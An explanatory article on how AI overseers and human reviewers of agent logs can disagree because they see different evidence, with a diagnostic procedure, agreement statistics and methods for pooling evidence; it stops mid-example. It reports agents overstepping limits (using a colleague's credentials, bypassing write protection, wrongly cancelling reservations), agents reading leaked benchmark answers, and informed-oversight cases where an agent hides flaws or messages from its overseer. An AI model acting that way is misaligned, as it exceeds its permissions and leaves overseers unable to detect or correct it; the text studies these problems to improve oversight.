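# When AI overseers and human reviewers see different evidence: finding, sharing and weighing it

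## What the AI can see and the reviewer cannot

An AI overseer is an AI system that judges, monitors or rates the work of another AI system. That other system is often an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools such as a web browser or a command line. A human reviewer judges the same work or checks the overseer's judgment of it. Both reach a verdict, for example that the agent handled a request correctly, and sometimes state how confident they are.

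A case's record is everything stored about it: messages, tool calls and their results, reasoning text, files and retrieved documents. A language model can read a record of several hundred steps in full, while a person with many cases to review usually sees a summary, an excerpt or the final answer. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of tool-using agents, has a template for what a human reviewer receives when automated judges disagree. The template includes much more than a summary, but still only part of the record: the disputed turns, the tool calls in them, the state of the environment before and after, and the labels the AI judges gave.

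If the overseer and the reviewer reach different verdicts, both may have reasoned well from different evidence. A designer can test whether their disagreement is evidential, meaning that it would disappear if both had the same evidence.

### Where the extra evidence comes from

The log of an agent's actions can contain a fault that the final reply does not reveal. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measures how much this matters using a simulated customer-support desk, where the written procedure requires the agent to check a customer's eligibility before issuing a refund. An agent that skips the check but refunds the right amount sends the same reply as an agent that followed the procedure. Mohammadi inserted single faults of six types into correct runs, and four of the types left the reply unchanged.

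A mid-sized language model that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these invisible faults, depending on the type. This looks like partial success, but the model flagged the corresponding correct runs just as often. Mohammadi captures the problem with a paired difference:

Δ = average of [v(faulty run) − v(same run without the fault)]

Here v is 1 if the judge flags a run and 0 if not. When the reply is unchanged, a judge who reads only the request and the reply sees the same material in both cases, so the expected Δ is zero. This holds for a person as well as a model, however intelligent the judge is. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

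It is less clear how often agents commit such faults on their own. When Mohammadi let a model run the support desk for 60 episodes, an automatic checker found 13 failures. In all of them the agent had stopped too early, which does change the reply. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran other agents on nine benchmarks and used a language model to search a large sample of the logs for problems. They found worse errors, including agents booking flights with the wrong credit card, which accuracy scores do not distinguish from a harmless failure.

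Some AI overseers don't have to rely on the agent's own account. The judge in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) has tools to look up what was on each screen and in the files, including text the agent never mentioned. In one version of the setup, it cannot see the agent's reasoning or the code the agent ran, so it has to judge from the state of the machine.

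The AI may also see context that the reviewer doesn't, such as earlier messages in a conversation or the rest of the software project to which a change belongs. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, and a reviewer reads the diff, the list of changed lines. A change can look correct in the diff and still break a distant file that depends on it. OpenAI has trained an AI code reviewer to deal with this problem. In a talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) described access to the full repository (all the project's files) as very important for the system's performance. At the time, the system reviewed every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories.

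Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) give more detail in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a blog post with the same title as the talk. They compared versions of the reviewer on recent changes to popular open-source projects, and human engineers graded the comments. Given only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also access the repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Extra context can therefore help rule out suspected problems as well as find real ones. But OpenAI added repository access and code execution together, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from context alone.

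Documents found by search are a third source. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent had come across the benchmark's own answers online, either in the published dataset or in a paper. An AI overseer that sees the agent opened such a page has a strong reason to ask whether it did the research, while a person who sees only the correct final answer has no reason to doubt it.

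An overseer can also search for documents that the agent never opened. Taylor and colleagues (2016) imagine a system that learns to write novels and plagiarizes one, rewording it enough to defeat a text search. Someone who reads only the new novel will have trouble noticing the plagiarism, which is easy to see with both books side by side.

### The deleted folder

An invented case will serve as the example throughout. A developer asks a coding agent to clean up after a test. Early in the session the developer also asks the agent to keep a certain data folder. The agent works through 400 steps and deletes the folder.

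The AI overseer has read all 400 steps, including the request to keep the folder, and concludes that the agent violated an explicit instruction. The human reviewer has seen only the agent's final summary and the code changes, neither of which mentions the request. But the reviewer knows of a ticket in the team's task tracker that approves the deletion, and concludes that the agent did nothing wrong.

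Both verdicts are reasonable given what each side knows. The overseer, which has no access to the ticket, says "violation", and the reviewer, who has never seen the request, says "acceptable". Learning the other's verdict would not help either of them much, because it would not tell them the fact they are missing. Even if they shared both facts, they would still have questions, such as whether the request or the ticket came later and whether the ticket covers the same folder.

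The example includes the ticket because the AI and the human reviewer can each lack evidence the other has. Trębacz noted that even an AI code reviewer with the full repository lacks the developers' intentions and often the full environment in which the code will run, so it has to make some calculated guesses. An overseer's place in the process can also limit what it sees. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's Auto-review, which approves or denies an agent's requests to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where the agent may work freely. Auto-review never examines some of what the agent does inside the sandbox.

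### Access, time and expertise

The reviewer of the deleted folder lacks access to the user's request because nobody supplied it. Even a reviewer with the whole record open can know less than the AI overseer if they lack the time or expertise to understand it.

Trębacz reported that several times the AI reviewer's comment on code Trębacz had written seemed wrong, and turned out to be right only after an hour of close study. Trębacz could see everything needed to check the comment, but few reviewers can spend an hour on each one. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade such comments also found them hard to judge, because they had not written the code and did not maintain it.

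Some reviewers lack the expertise to judge the agent commands they approve. Before Auto-review, users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to approve each action outside the sandbox, unless they switched the restrictions off. They could see the full command, but Trębacz and colleagues report that users approved commands without fully understanding the consequences, because of inexperience, fatigue or both. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had set up rules that allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets through almost anything.

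Sharing evidence mainly helps reviewers who lack access to it. In the folder case, one sentence from the log could change the reviewer's mind. A reviewer who cannot tell what a command does gains little from seeing 400 more commands, and one who is short of time may end up worse off. Sharing can also save time if it points the reviewer to the one decisive step. But a procedure that assumes every uninformed reviewer lacks access will send out a lot of material that nobody can use.

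AI overseers can also miss what matters in the evidence they have. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested AI judges on simulated airline and retail customer service. In a hand-labeled sample of 120 episodes, people confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed the database when it should not have, for instance by canceling a reservation against the airline's policy. A small model, GPT-4.1 mini, read shortened transcripts and passed all 11. With the complete transcripts it still passed 10, and with the policy document as well it passed all 11. The strongest judge Im tried passed 6. Given the policy, that judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the episodes the agent had handled correctly.

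Mohammadi found a similar gap. The model that caught every invisible fault in the log mostly missed false promises added to the reply, such as a claim to have canceled a subscription when the record shows no cancellation. Instructions mattered too. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, it missed many of the faults that it caught when told to check each step. So an AI overseer given the whole record has more evidence in its input than the reviewer does, but it may not use that evidence.

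### Informed oversight and the human label

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the underlying problem in 2016 and called it "informed oversight". As Taylor and colleagues relay his point, an overseer can be smarter than the system it supervises and still miss bad actions, because some are easier to carry out than to detect. They distinguish this problem from scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems when human feedback is expensive. Informed oversight can be difficult even when feedback is cheap, because the system is complex and possibly deceptive. The distinction is close to the one between lacking access to evidence and lacking time to review it.

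Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, states this problem formally. A strong overseer B supervises a weaker agent A, which produces an output y. The output's real value to B is U(y), and A's reward, B(y), is B's estimate of that value. If the estimate uses everything A knows about y, A does best by producing what B really wants. But if A knows something relevant that B does not, the reward can differ from the real value, and A may earn just as much with a worse output.

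The entry's first example is a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. The agent solves the puzzle and hands over only part of its solution. The overseer is better at Sudoku, but its own solutions mostly differ from the agent's, so it cannot tell whether the part belongs to any valid solution. A comment under the entry notes that the agent can easily settle this by justifying its answer, for example by showing the full solution. In a harder example, the agent produces pictures of cats that might contain hidden messages the overseer cannot detect. A short proof can show that a picture is bad but not that it is good. Sharing evidence works best in cases like the Sudoku, where one side holds evidence that settles the matter once the other side sees it.

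This matters because developers often treat a human label as the truth when they score an AI overseer, so every mismatch counts as the overseer's mistake. In the folder case, the overseer would lose a point because it had read the user's request. Im also uses human labels as the reference, but both annotators had the policy, the full transcript and the agent's changes to the database, and neither saw the automatic evaluators' verdicts. Shared evidence makes these labels more credible but not certain, since the annotators still disagreed on at least one of three questions in 62 of the 120 episodes and had to settle those in a meeting.

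A test set built from human findings also gives an AI overseer no credit for correctly finding problems that people missed. When OpenAI tested how its code reviewer performs with less computing time, the test set contained only problems that people had already confirmed. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that such a test cannot show whether any new finding is correct. Mohammadi avoids this difficulty by planting the faults, so the right labels are known from the start, but this is possible only in a simulation.

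Human judgments also shape the models themselves through training on human ratings. People score or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and training adjusts the first model toward outputs that the second scores highly. If the raters see only some of what happened (partial observation), this process can reward an agent for how its work looks to them. Researchers have proposed debate as one way to help a less informed person judge. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides between them. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, starts with less information than either debater and depends on each to bring up what the other leaves out.

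## Finding out whether a disagreement comes from different evidence

A team can test whether a disagreement comes from different evidence by giving the AI overseer and the human reviewer the same evidence and seeing whether they still disagree. The result can be misleading, because a reviewer who learns what the AI concluded may go along with it, and a model's verdict can change by chance from one run to the next.

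### The procedure

1. Record both verdicts, with reasons, before either side sees the other's. Each side also notes which rule it applied, and each may answer "cannot tell".
2. List what each side saw. For the AI overseer this is the exact text of its input, which software can store. For the reviewer it is the evidence packet (the selection from the record that they received) plus anything they know from elsewhere, so somebody has to ask them.
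3. Show the reviewer the items that only the AI had, without the AI's verdict or reasoning, and ask the original question again.
4. Rerun the AI overseer without those items.
5. Rerun it once more with its full original input plus the items that only the reviewer had.

After steps 3 and 5, both sides hold the same evidence, so comparing those two verdicts tests whether the disagreement came from different evidence. Step 4 checks whether the extra items affected the AI's original verdict.

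Steps 4 and 5 need several runs each. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave AI agents math problems and ran 948 of the questions twice under identical conditions, with the models' randomness setting at zero. One model still got 34 of its 432 questions right in one run and wrong in the other. An overseer's verdict could also flip between identical runs, so one changed verdict in one rerun proves little. If the overseer returns "violation" in nine runs out of ten with an item and in two out of ten without it, the item matters.

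Step 3 can accidentally reveal the AI's verdict. If reviewers receive a second packet only when the AI disagreed with them, they will soon learn that a second packet means disagreement. Also sending one in some cases where the AI agreed hides this. Ready-made forms can reveal the verdict too. The *BLINDSPOT* template for human reviewers includes the AI judges' labels, so a team using it would have to remove them or collect the reviewers' own verdicts before showing them the form.

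### Reading the results

In the case of the deleted folder, the AI overseer returned "violation" because of the request, and the reviewer answered "acceptable" because of the ticket. The main patterns are these:

| Reviewer, after seeing the request | AI without the request | AI with the request and the ticket | Likely source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | Acceptable | Violation | Different evidence; the AI's item settles it |
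| Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Different evidence; the reviewer's item settles it |
| Acceptable | Acceptable | Violation | A different reading of the standard, or an error in using the evidence |
| Acceptable | Violation | Violation | The AI's verdict did not depend on the request; check its reasons for an error first |
| Violation | Acceptable | Acceptable | Each item persuaded the other side; probably an unclear standard |
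| Cannot tell | Any | Cannot tell | Nobody can decide the case on the present record |

The details of the ticket determine which row applies. If the ticket is newer than the request and names the same folder, the overseer should change its verdict to "acceptable". If it is a month older than the request, the reviewer should change theirs. If it has no date, both may need to answer "cannot tell".

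The third row has two possible explanations. The standard (the rule or rubric for judging the case) may require the agent to follow explicit instructions without stating whether an approved ticket can override them. Or the AI may have had the ticket in its input and overlooked it. One way to tell these apart is to add the missing clause about tickets to the rule and ask both sides again. If they now agree, the wording was the problem. If the AI still returns "violation" under a rule that lets tickets override instructions, and its reasons never mention the ticket, it has made an error.

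It also helps to have a second person review the same evidence. If the two reviewers disagree, the rule or the case is probably unclear. If they agree with each other but not with the AI, an AI error becomes more likely, though they may share a misreading. The reviewer can also be wrong. If a reviewer lacks the time or expertise to use the new items, the result will fall in the same row of the table as if they had read the rule differently.

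### Keeping the verdicts independent

Many validation studies skip step 1. Adeniji and colleagues audited simple programs that label the logs of AI agents. The agents solved math problems with a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong number. For each log, the programs recorded, for example, whether the final answer was correct and whether the agent had checked the calculator's result.

One of the researchers reviewed 90 logs while seeing the automatic labels. For 67 of them, the reviewer confirmed all the labels in one step instead of answering each question separately. The label for a correct final answer matched the reviewer's judgment every time, but all of those matches came from one-step confirmations, so it is hard to know how much the reviewer checked. Adeniji and colleagues acknowledge that this favors agreement. They also had two annotators label 40 randomly chosen logs without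 seeing any labels. These annotators agreed with the correctness label every time too, which established that the label was reliable.

The label for checking the calculator did much worse, although the raw figures hide it. Program and reviewer gave the same answer on 67 of 81 logs, or 83%. The reported totals imply these counts:

| | Reviewer: agent checked | Reviewer: agent did not check | Total |
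|---|---|---|---|
| Program: agent checked | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Program: agent did not check | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Total | 6 | 75 | 81 |

Most agents did not check, so two reviewers who answered "no" most of the time would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two agree. The other term, p_e, is the share on which they would agree if each gave "yes" and "no" as often as they actually did but without regard to the case. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for anything worse. For the 81 logs:

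p_o = 67/81 = 0.827

p_e = (16/81 × 6/81) + (65/81 × 75/81) = 0.758

κ = (0.827 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758) = 0.29

A program that never reported a check would have matched the reviewer on 75 of the 81 logs (93%), but its kappa would be zero.

Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested an AI monitor against blind human labels on 120 cases and found 88% agreement and a kappa of 0.73. The raw agreement is only about six points higher than for the 81 logs, but the agreement and kappa together imply that chance would produce about 57% agreement on these cases, compared with 76% on the logs.

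Kappa measures how much two sides agree, but not why they disagree. In the math audit, the two blind annotators had kappas of 0.28 and −0.18 with the program, and only 0.29 with each other. When people reading the same log disagree this much about what counts as a check, the standard is a more likely cause than missing evidence. The program was also at fault, because it counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop.

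A more serious problem arises when people see the AI's verdict and then revise their own. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether chatbot replies expressed social bias. Three of the researchers first labeled 125 replies independently. Their majority verdict matched the AI's on 79% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.31. Each annotator then returned to the replies where they had disagreed with the AI, saw its label and rationale, and decided whether the label was acceptable. Agreement rose to 97% and kappa to 0.91.

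Hida and colleagues warn against treating the second set of figures as an independent measure of agreement, and the design explains why. The annotators revisited only their disagreements with the AI, so their labels could move toward it but never away. If agreement starts at p and people accept a share a of the disputed AI labels, it ends at

p + a(1 − p)

which can never be lower than p. Going from 79% to 97% takes an acceptance rate of about 86%. A judge with wrong labels and persuasive rationales could achieve the same. The question had also changed, from whether a reply was biased to whether the AI's label was acceptable, and many borderline replies allow two acceptable labels. Seeing a verdict also sways people for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

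Agreement among the three annotators also rose, from 74% to 83%, but they had all just read the same rationales, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the truth had become clearer. The second phase cannot show that the AI was right, but it can still help a team find ambiguous cases, which is how Hida and colleagues used it.

### What remains after both sides have the same evidence

In some settings, AI and human verdicts are closer when both see the same evidence. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three law-trained annotators read 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with an opinion of the Court and a dissent. They read the two opinions together and answered 14 questions about the legal philosophy of each, such as whether its author followed the text of a law or its purpose. Ten language models then answered the same questions, once with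 both opinions and once with each opinion alone. Every model agreed more with the annotators when it had both.

This is close to step 5 of the procedure, in which the AI receives what the human had. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of evidence, because the instructions for the paired reading also advised the models to use the contrast between the opinions. The annotators all had the same material but agreed on only 69% of the answers, so equal evidence could not have removed every difference.

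AI overseers and human reviewers can disagree over the standard even when the facts are clear. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) studied coding agents that do more than the user asked. Separate AI judges looked for three behaviors: using a colleague's credentials, getting around a file's write protection, and changing files when the user had only asked questions. To check the judges, a human annotator read 30 of the logs, ten for each behavior, using the same rubric but not seeing the judges' verdicts. The sample deliberately included borderline cases.

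The annotator reached a definite verdict on 28 logs and agreed with the AI on 25. In the other three, the agent had only been asked questions but edited a file while answering, changing only comments or documentation. The annotator considered these edits too minor to count. The rubric covers any "editing, creating, or deleting files while answering", so the AI was right under that wording.

If the human labels are treated as correct, Lim and Neo calculate that only 55% of this judge's positive findings would be correct. They kept the strict rubric and attributed the disagreements to the annotator's misreading. That is a fair reading of the text, but a team that only cares about changes to working code might reasonably side with the annotator and rewrite the rule. It would then be measuring a different behavior and would have to validate the judge again. More evidence would not have helped,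 because both sides already had evidence of what the agent had edited.

Unclear rules and unclear cases tend to be hard for both people and models. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers and 13 language models labeled 100 texts from each study under identical instructions, and the researchers did not discuss the texts with each other. They then set one person's labels aside and checked whether the other two agreed.

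In the seven studies where people agreed most overall, the models matched the third person on about 89% of the texts where the other two agreed, but on only 66% of those where they disagreed. In the other seven studies, the rates were 81% and 65%. Random guessing between the two labels would match 50% of the time. So if an AI overseer disagrees with a reviewer on a case that would also split two reviewers, the disagreement is weak evidence of an AI error.

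Nakamura and colleagues also rewrote the instructions for one task, adding clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that works for more than two reviewers. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the people, while two small, older ones did worse under the longer instructions. The texts were the same, so the gain did not come from new evidence. Some of it may have come from practice, since the same people labeled the same texts twice.

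An AI can also get the answer wrong even when it has everything it needs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury received the code, the reasoning and final answer of the model that wrote the analysis, and a reference answer. Of 34 analyses that a human with security knowledge had judged incorrect, the jury called 4 incorrect, 27 partially correct and 3 correct.

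According to one analysis, null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, but two human experts rejected it. The functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the first null character, so the program reserves enough memory.

A second expert graded one model's analyses using exactly the jury's inputs and reached a kappa of 0.56 with the first expert, while the jury's kappa with either expert was about 0.15. Neither missing evidence nor an impossible task therefore accounts for these results. Li and colleagues also changed the standard by requiring the jury to quote code in support of each condition for a flaw, but this did not help much, and the jury then called hardly any analysis correct.

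The 4 in 34 figure does not estimate everyday performance, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose a test set with many jury errors. They also expect newer models to do better. Still, the result shows why we need to keep looking for the cause of a disagreement even when the AI has full access to the evidence. The two experts agreed moderately with each other but the jury agreed with neither, as you would expect if the jury had used the evidence wrongly. In Nakamura's texts, by contrast, people and models struggled in the same places.

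### Why "cannot tell" must be an allowed answer

A reviewer who has only the agent's summary of the folder case may not know whether the deletion was allowed. If the form offers only "violation" and "acceptable", they will probably choose "acceptable", since they can see nothing wrong. The database then records a disagreement with the AI, even though the reviewer had no view. Forced answers can also create false agreement.

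In the check by Lim and Neo, the annotator marked two of the 30 logs "can't tell" because they contained too little evidence to determine whether the agent had bypassed the protection on a file. Lim and Neo left both out of the agreement figures instead of counting them as cases without the behavior, so agreement was 25 of 28, or 89%. If the annotator had been forced to guess on those two logs, agreement could have been anywhere from 25 to 27 of 30.

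People can disagree about whether a case can be decided. In the security study, the second expert reviewed 59 analyses and gave a definite label to only 54, while the first expert had given one to all 59. Li and colleagues treat "uncertain" as a completed judgment that the material does not support a reliable label, not as a skipped question.

The option also needs a definition, or it becomes a way to avoid hard cases. Zheng and colleagues told their models to choose "Unknown/Hard to Say" only if an opinion contained no relevant evidence or the evidence was balanced, not merely because the evidence was implicit. Every model chose this answer more often where the annotators had split. But for seven of the ten models, the most common mismatch was the model answering "hard to say" where a person had picked a side. A model may therefore choose the option too often, even if it tends to choose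 it in the right cases.

A reviewer who answers "cannot tell" should add what information would settle the matter. An answer such as "I would need to know whether the user asked to keep this folder" leads to step 3. If the reviewer still cannot tell after seeing everything, the case belongs in the last row of the table, and nobody should force it into a category to complete the data. Nakamura and colleagues point out that coding all unclear texts as "no" can raise agreement while making the measurement less valid. They propose calculating a result twice, counting every undecided case first as "no" and then as "yes", and reporting the range.

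### Counting errors in a batch

An invented batch shows how much the diagnosis can change an error rate. An AI overseer and human reviewers judge the same 1,000 cases and disagree on 100. A team that treats the human verdict as the truth reports that the AI is wrong in 10% of cases. Another team puts all 100 disagreements through the procedure and finds the following:

| What settled the disagreement | Cases | The AI's first verdict |
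|---|---|---|
| The AI's evidence | 45 | Right |
| The reviewer's evidence | 20 | Wrong |
| A clearer standard | 25 | Defensible under the old wording |
| Nothing | 10 | Unknown |

The AI was wrong in at least 20 cases, or 2%. If it was also wrong in all 10 undecided cases, its error rate was 3%. The diagnosis therefore gives a range of 2% to 3%, compared with 10% from the simple count. The reviewers' first verdicts were wrong in at least 45 cases, which the simple count could not show.

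This range depends on how the team treats the 25 cases about the standard. The team counts them against neither side, because the old wording allowed both verdicts. If the wording had been clear and the AI had misread it every time, the upper limit would be 5.5%. The batch also contains no case in which one side misused its evidence, as the security jury did. A real batch would have some, and each would count as an error against the side that made it.

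Fixing the 20 AI errors may not require a better model. In cases like the folder, the AI reasoned well but had not seen the ticket, so access to the task tracker would fix the problem. The 45 cases require better evidence packets for the reviewers, and the 25 cases require an edit to the rule.

The calculation also assumes that both sides are right whenever they agree, both in the disagreements they resolved and, more importantly, in the 900 cases where they agreed from the start. But both may have missed the same fault or trusted the same misleading summary. If 2% of those 900 verdicts are wrong, that adds 18 AI errors, and the range rises from 2–3% to 3.8–4.8%.

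The team can test the assumption by having someone examine the full records of a random sample of the agreed cases. These can be the same agreed cases that receive a second packet to hide which cases are in dispute. But the sample has to be fairly large. If the team examines 100 of the 900 and finds no errors, the other 800 could still plausibly contain about 25 (the upper limit at 95% confidence), more than the 20 AI errors the diagnosis found.

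## Pooling evidence instead of averaging verdicts

Once a team knows that the AI overseer and the human reviewer disagree because they hold different evidence, it still has to combine that evidence. Averaging the two verdicts, the obvious shortcut, gives the wrong answer in the case of the deleted folder.

Suppose the team has data on 10,000 earlier deletions by coding agents, of which 1,000 were violations. The log contains a request to keep the folder in 72% of the violations and 2% of the acceptable deletions. A ticket approving the deletion exists for 5% of the violations and 90% of the acceptable deletions.

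| Evidence | Violations | Acceptable deletions | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Request in the log | 720 | 180 | 80% |
| Ticket | 50 | 8,100 | 0.6% |
| Request and ticket | 36 | 162 | 18% |

The overseer has read the request and puts the chance of a violation at 80%, while the reviewer knows about the ticket and puts it at 0.6%. Their average is about 40%, but only 18% of the deletions with both a request and a ticket were violations.

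The calculation is easier with odds. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the odds of a violation are 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is among violations than among acceptable deletions. The ratio is 72/2 = 36 for the request and 5/90 = 1/18 for the ticket:

Overseer: 1/9 × 36 = 4, or 80%

Reviewer: 1/9 × 1/18 = 1/162, or 0.6%

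Both: 1/9 × 36 × 1/18 = 2/9, or 18%

Whether 18% is enough to act on depends on the cost of each kind of mistake.

Multiplying works only if the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. Among violations, tickets must be equally common in cases with and without a request, and the same must hold among acceptable deletions. I assumed this in the last row of the table, but it could easily be false in a real case. For example, how much weight the ticket deserves may depend on whether it is newer than the request.

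The two sides can compare the dates if they exchange the request and the ticket, but not if they exchange only their estimates of 80% and 0.6%. Exchanging only the verdicts "violation" and "acceptable" is even worse, because it also hides that the reviewer is much more certain than the overseer.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Now suppose the reviewer has no ticket but has read the same line of the log as the overseer. Both put the chance of a violation at 80%, and 80% is the right answer, since a request does not become stronger evidence when a second reader sees it. A team that treats the two verdicts as independent would multiply by 36 twice:

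1/9 × 36 × 36 = 144, or 99%

If the reviewer had instead found separate evidence of the same strength, such as a complaint from the developer that the data is gone, 99% would be right and the average of 80% would be too low. Both verdicts are 80% in either situation, but the correct answers differ, so no formula that uses only the verdicts can get both right.

Economists use the term correlation neglect for this mistake of treating opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. The overlap can be harder to see than a shared line of the log. The reviewer may have heard about the request from a colleague who had read about it in an alert from the overseer, or both sides may have relied on the agent's own summary. To avoid double counting, the team has to trace each item to its original source.

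### Reaching agreement by exchanging estimates

Sharing all the evidence can take too long, and the other side may not understand some of it. How well can two parties do by exchanging only their estimates?

The classic answer is a theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976. It concerns Bayesians, people who start with prior probabilities and update them on new evidence, as in the calculation above. If two honest Bayesians have the same prior and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if neither knows what the other's evidence is. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that common knowledge means each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. The intuition, according to *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022), is that it is not rational for both people to keep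 believing that they know more than the other.

In the folder case, the reviewer announces 0.6%. The overseer knows that the reviewer started from 10%, so it can work out that the reviewer's evidence divides the odds by 18, even without knowing that the evidence is a ticket. If the overseer also knows that this evidence is independent of its own, it divides its own odds by 18 and answers 18%. The reviewer can then work backward in the same way and agree.

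People rarely talk like Bayesians who share a prior. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson imagines that Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of existing by 2050. Alice hears this and still says 90%. If they were Bayesians with the same prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. Most of us would expect Bob to move much less.

Aaronson wanted to know how long such a conversation has to last. Two Bayesians take turns announcing their current estimates, and the aim is for the estimates to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of messages they need is at most of the order of

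1/(δε²)

This formula does not depend on how much each side knows, so the limit is the same for a log of 400 steps and a log of 4 million. Each message can be as short as two bits. But with ε and δ both at 0.1, the formula gives 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor. Many conversations would end before reaching this upper limit, but no reviewer could exchange anywhere near that many messages for each case.

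The reasoning required is an even bigger obstacle. To learn from an estimate, a Bayesian has to consider all the evidence that could have led the other side to it. Aaronson found a way for people with limited computing power to imitate this, but it takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he concedes is not practical.

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) replace the assumption of perfect rationality with a condition that a team can check in its data. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the cases they rate at 70% turn out to be violations, and likewise for every other number. Conversation calibration requires this to hold for each combination of a forecast and the other side's previous forecast. For example, of the cases in which the reviewer said 10% and the overseer then answered 30%, about 30% should be violations.

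If both sides meet this condition over a long enough series of cases, their estimates come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a share δ of the cases. This matches Aaronson's limit without requiring a shared prior. In those cases, the final estimates also have a lower squared error than either side's first estimates, and longer conversations reduce the error more. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for turning any predictive model into one that meets the condition. In another version, each side names only its preferred action, so the human doesn't have to give numbers.

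Using this method for oversight raises two difficulties. It calibrates the model, but the human has to become calibrated some other way. It also requires both to learn the true answer after each case, and a team may never find out whether a deletion was a violation. The team could perhaps use a sample of cases that somebody has investigated thoroughly.

### Agreeing without learning anything

Even perfectly rational people can agree on a poor estimate. Suppose Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin in private, and the question is whether the two coins differ. Whichever side Alice sees, Bob's coin is equally likely to match or differ, so Alice says 50%. Bob says 50% for the same reason.

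Alice and Bob agree at once, but neither learns anything, and more rounds would not help, because each would say 50% whatever their coin showed. Yet if either revealed their coin, the other could answer with certainty. Kong and Schoenebeck call this a false consensus. It arises even though Alice and Bob have the same prior, are honest, and make perfectly calibrated forecasts (the coins do differ half the time).

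Something similar can happen with the folder. Suppose both sides know that there was a request and a ticket, and that whichever came later counts. The overseer knows only the date of the request, and the reviewer knows only the date of the ticket. If neither date alone is much evidence of the order, both estimates may stay close to 50%, although comparing the dates would settle the case. The example also shows a risk in selecting evidence, because an overseer that passes on only what changed its own estimate will leave out the date.

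*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) identifies a condition that rules out a false consensus. The two sides' evidence must be substitutes, meaning that Alice's evidence is worth no more to somebody who already has Bob's than to somebody who doesn't. The coins are complements, which is the opposite case. A person who has seen neither coin says 50%, for a squared error of 1/4. Seeing Alice's coin alone does not reduce this error, but seeing it after Bob's reduces the error to zero.

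If the pieces of evidence remain substitutes whatever the two have already told each other, close agreement between their estimates means that both are close to the estimate they would have reached by sharing everything. Kong and Schoenebeck prove a similar result for evidence that is independent given the outcome, which is the assumption behind the last row of the folder table. So exchanging estimates works for the request and the ticket as long as that assumption holds, but it doesn't work for the two dates.

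The way agreement is measured matters when violations are rare. Frongillo and colleagues point out that if one person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at one in 10 billion, the squared difference is tiny, although the two arguably disagree strongly. The researchers also prove their result for other measures, including some under which such estimates are far apart.

These results still assume ideal reasoners. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. It compares the two sides' final predictions with those of the best model, from a chosen class, that sees both sides' evidence. Over a long series of cases, its protocol does about as well as that model, provided that whenever a model with all the evidence can beat a constant guess, at least one side can do so too, if only slightly, using its own evidence. This condition holds for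 linear models but fails for the coins, where neither side can do better than 50% alone.

Collina and colleagues also prove that one exchange of predictions is not always enough. They construct a case in which the best prediction from all the evidence is a simple linear function, but no formula that combines the two sides' separate best predictions, including any kind of average, does as well. To do as well, the two sides have to respond to each other's predictions.

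Exchanging verdicts without probabilities loses even more. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a task in which Alice has two clues and Bob has one. In one version, Alice's first clue puts the probability of "yes" at 70%. Bob's clue would move this to either 85% or 55%, and Alice can interpret her second clue only if she knows which. Suppose it is 55%, and Alice's second clue lowers it to 45%, so the right answer is "no".

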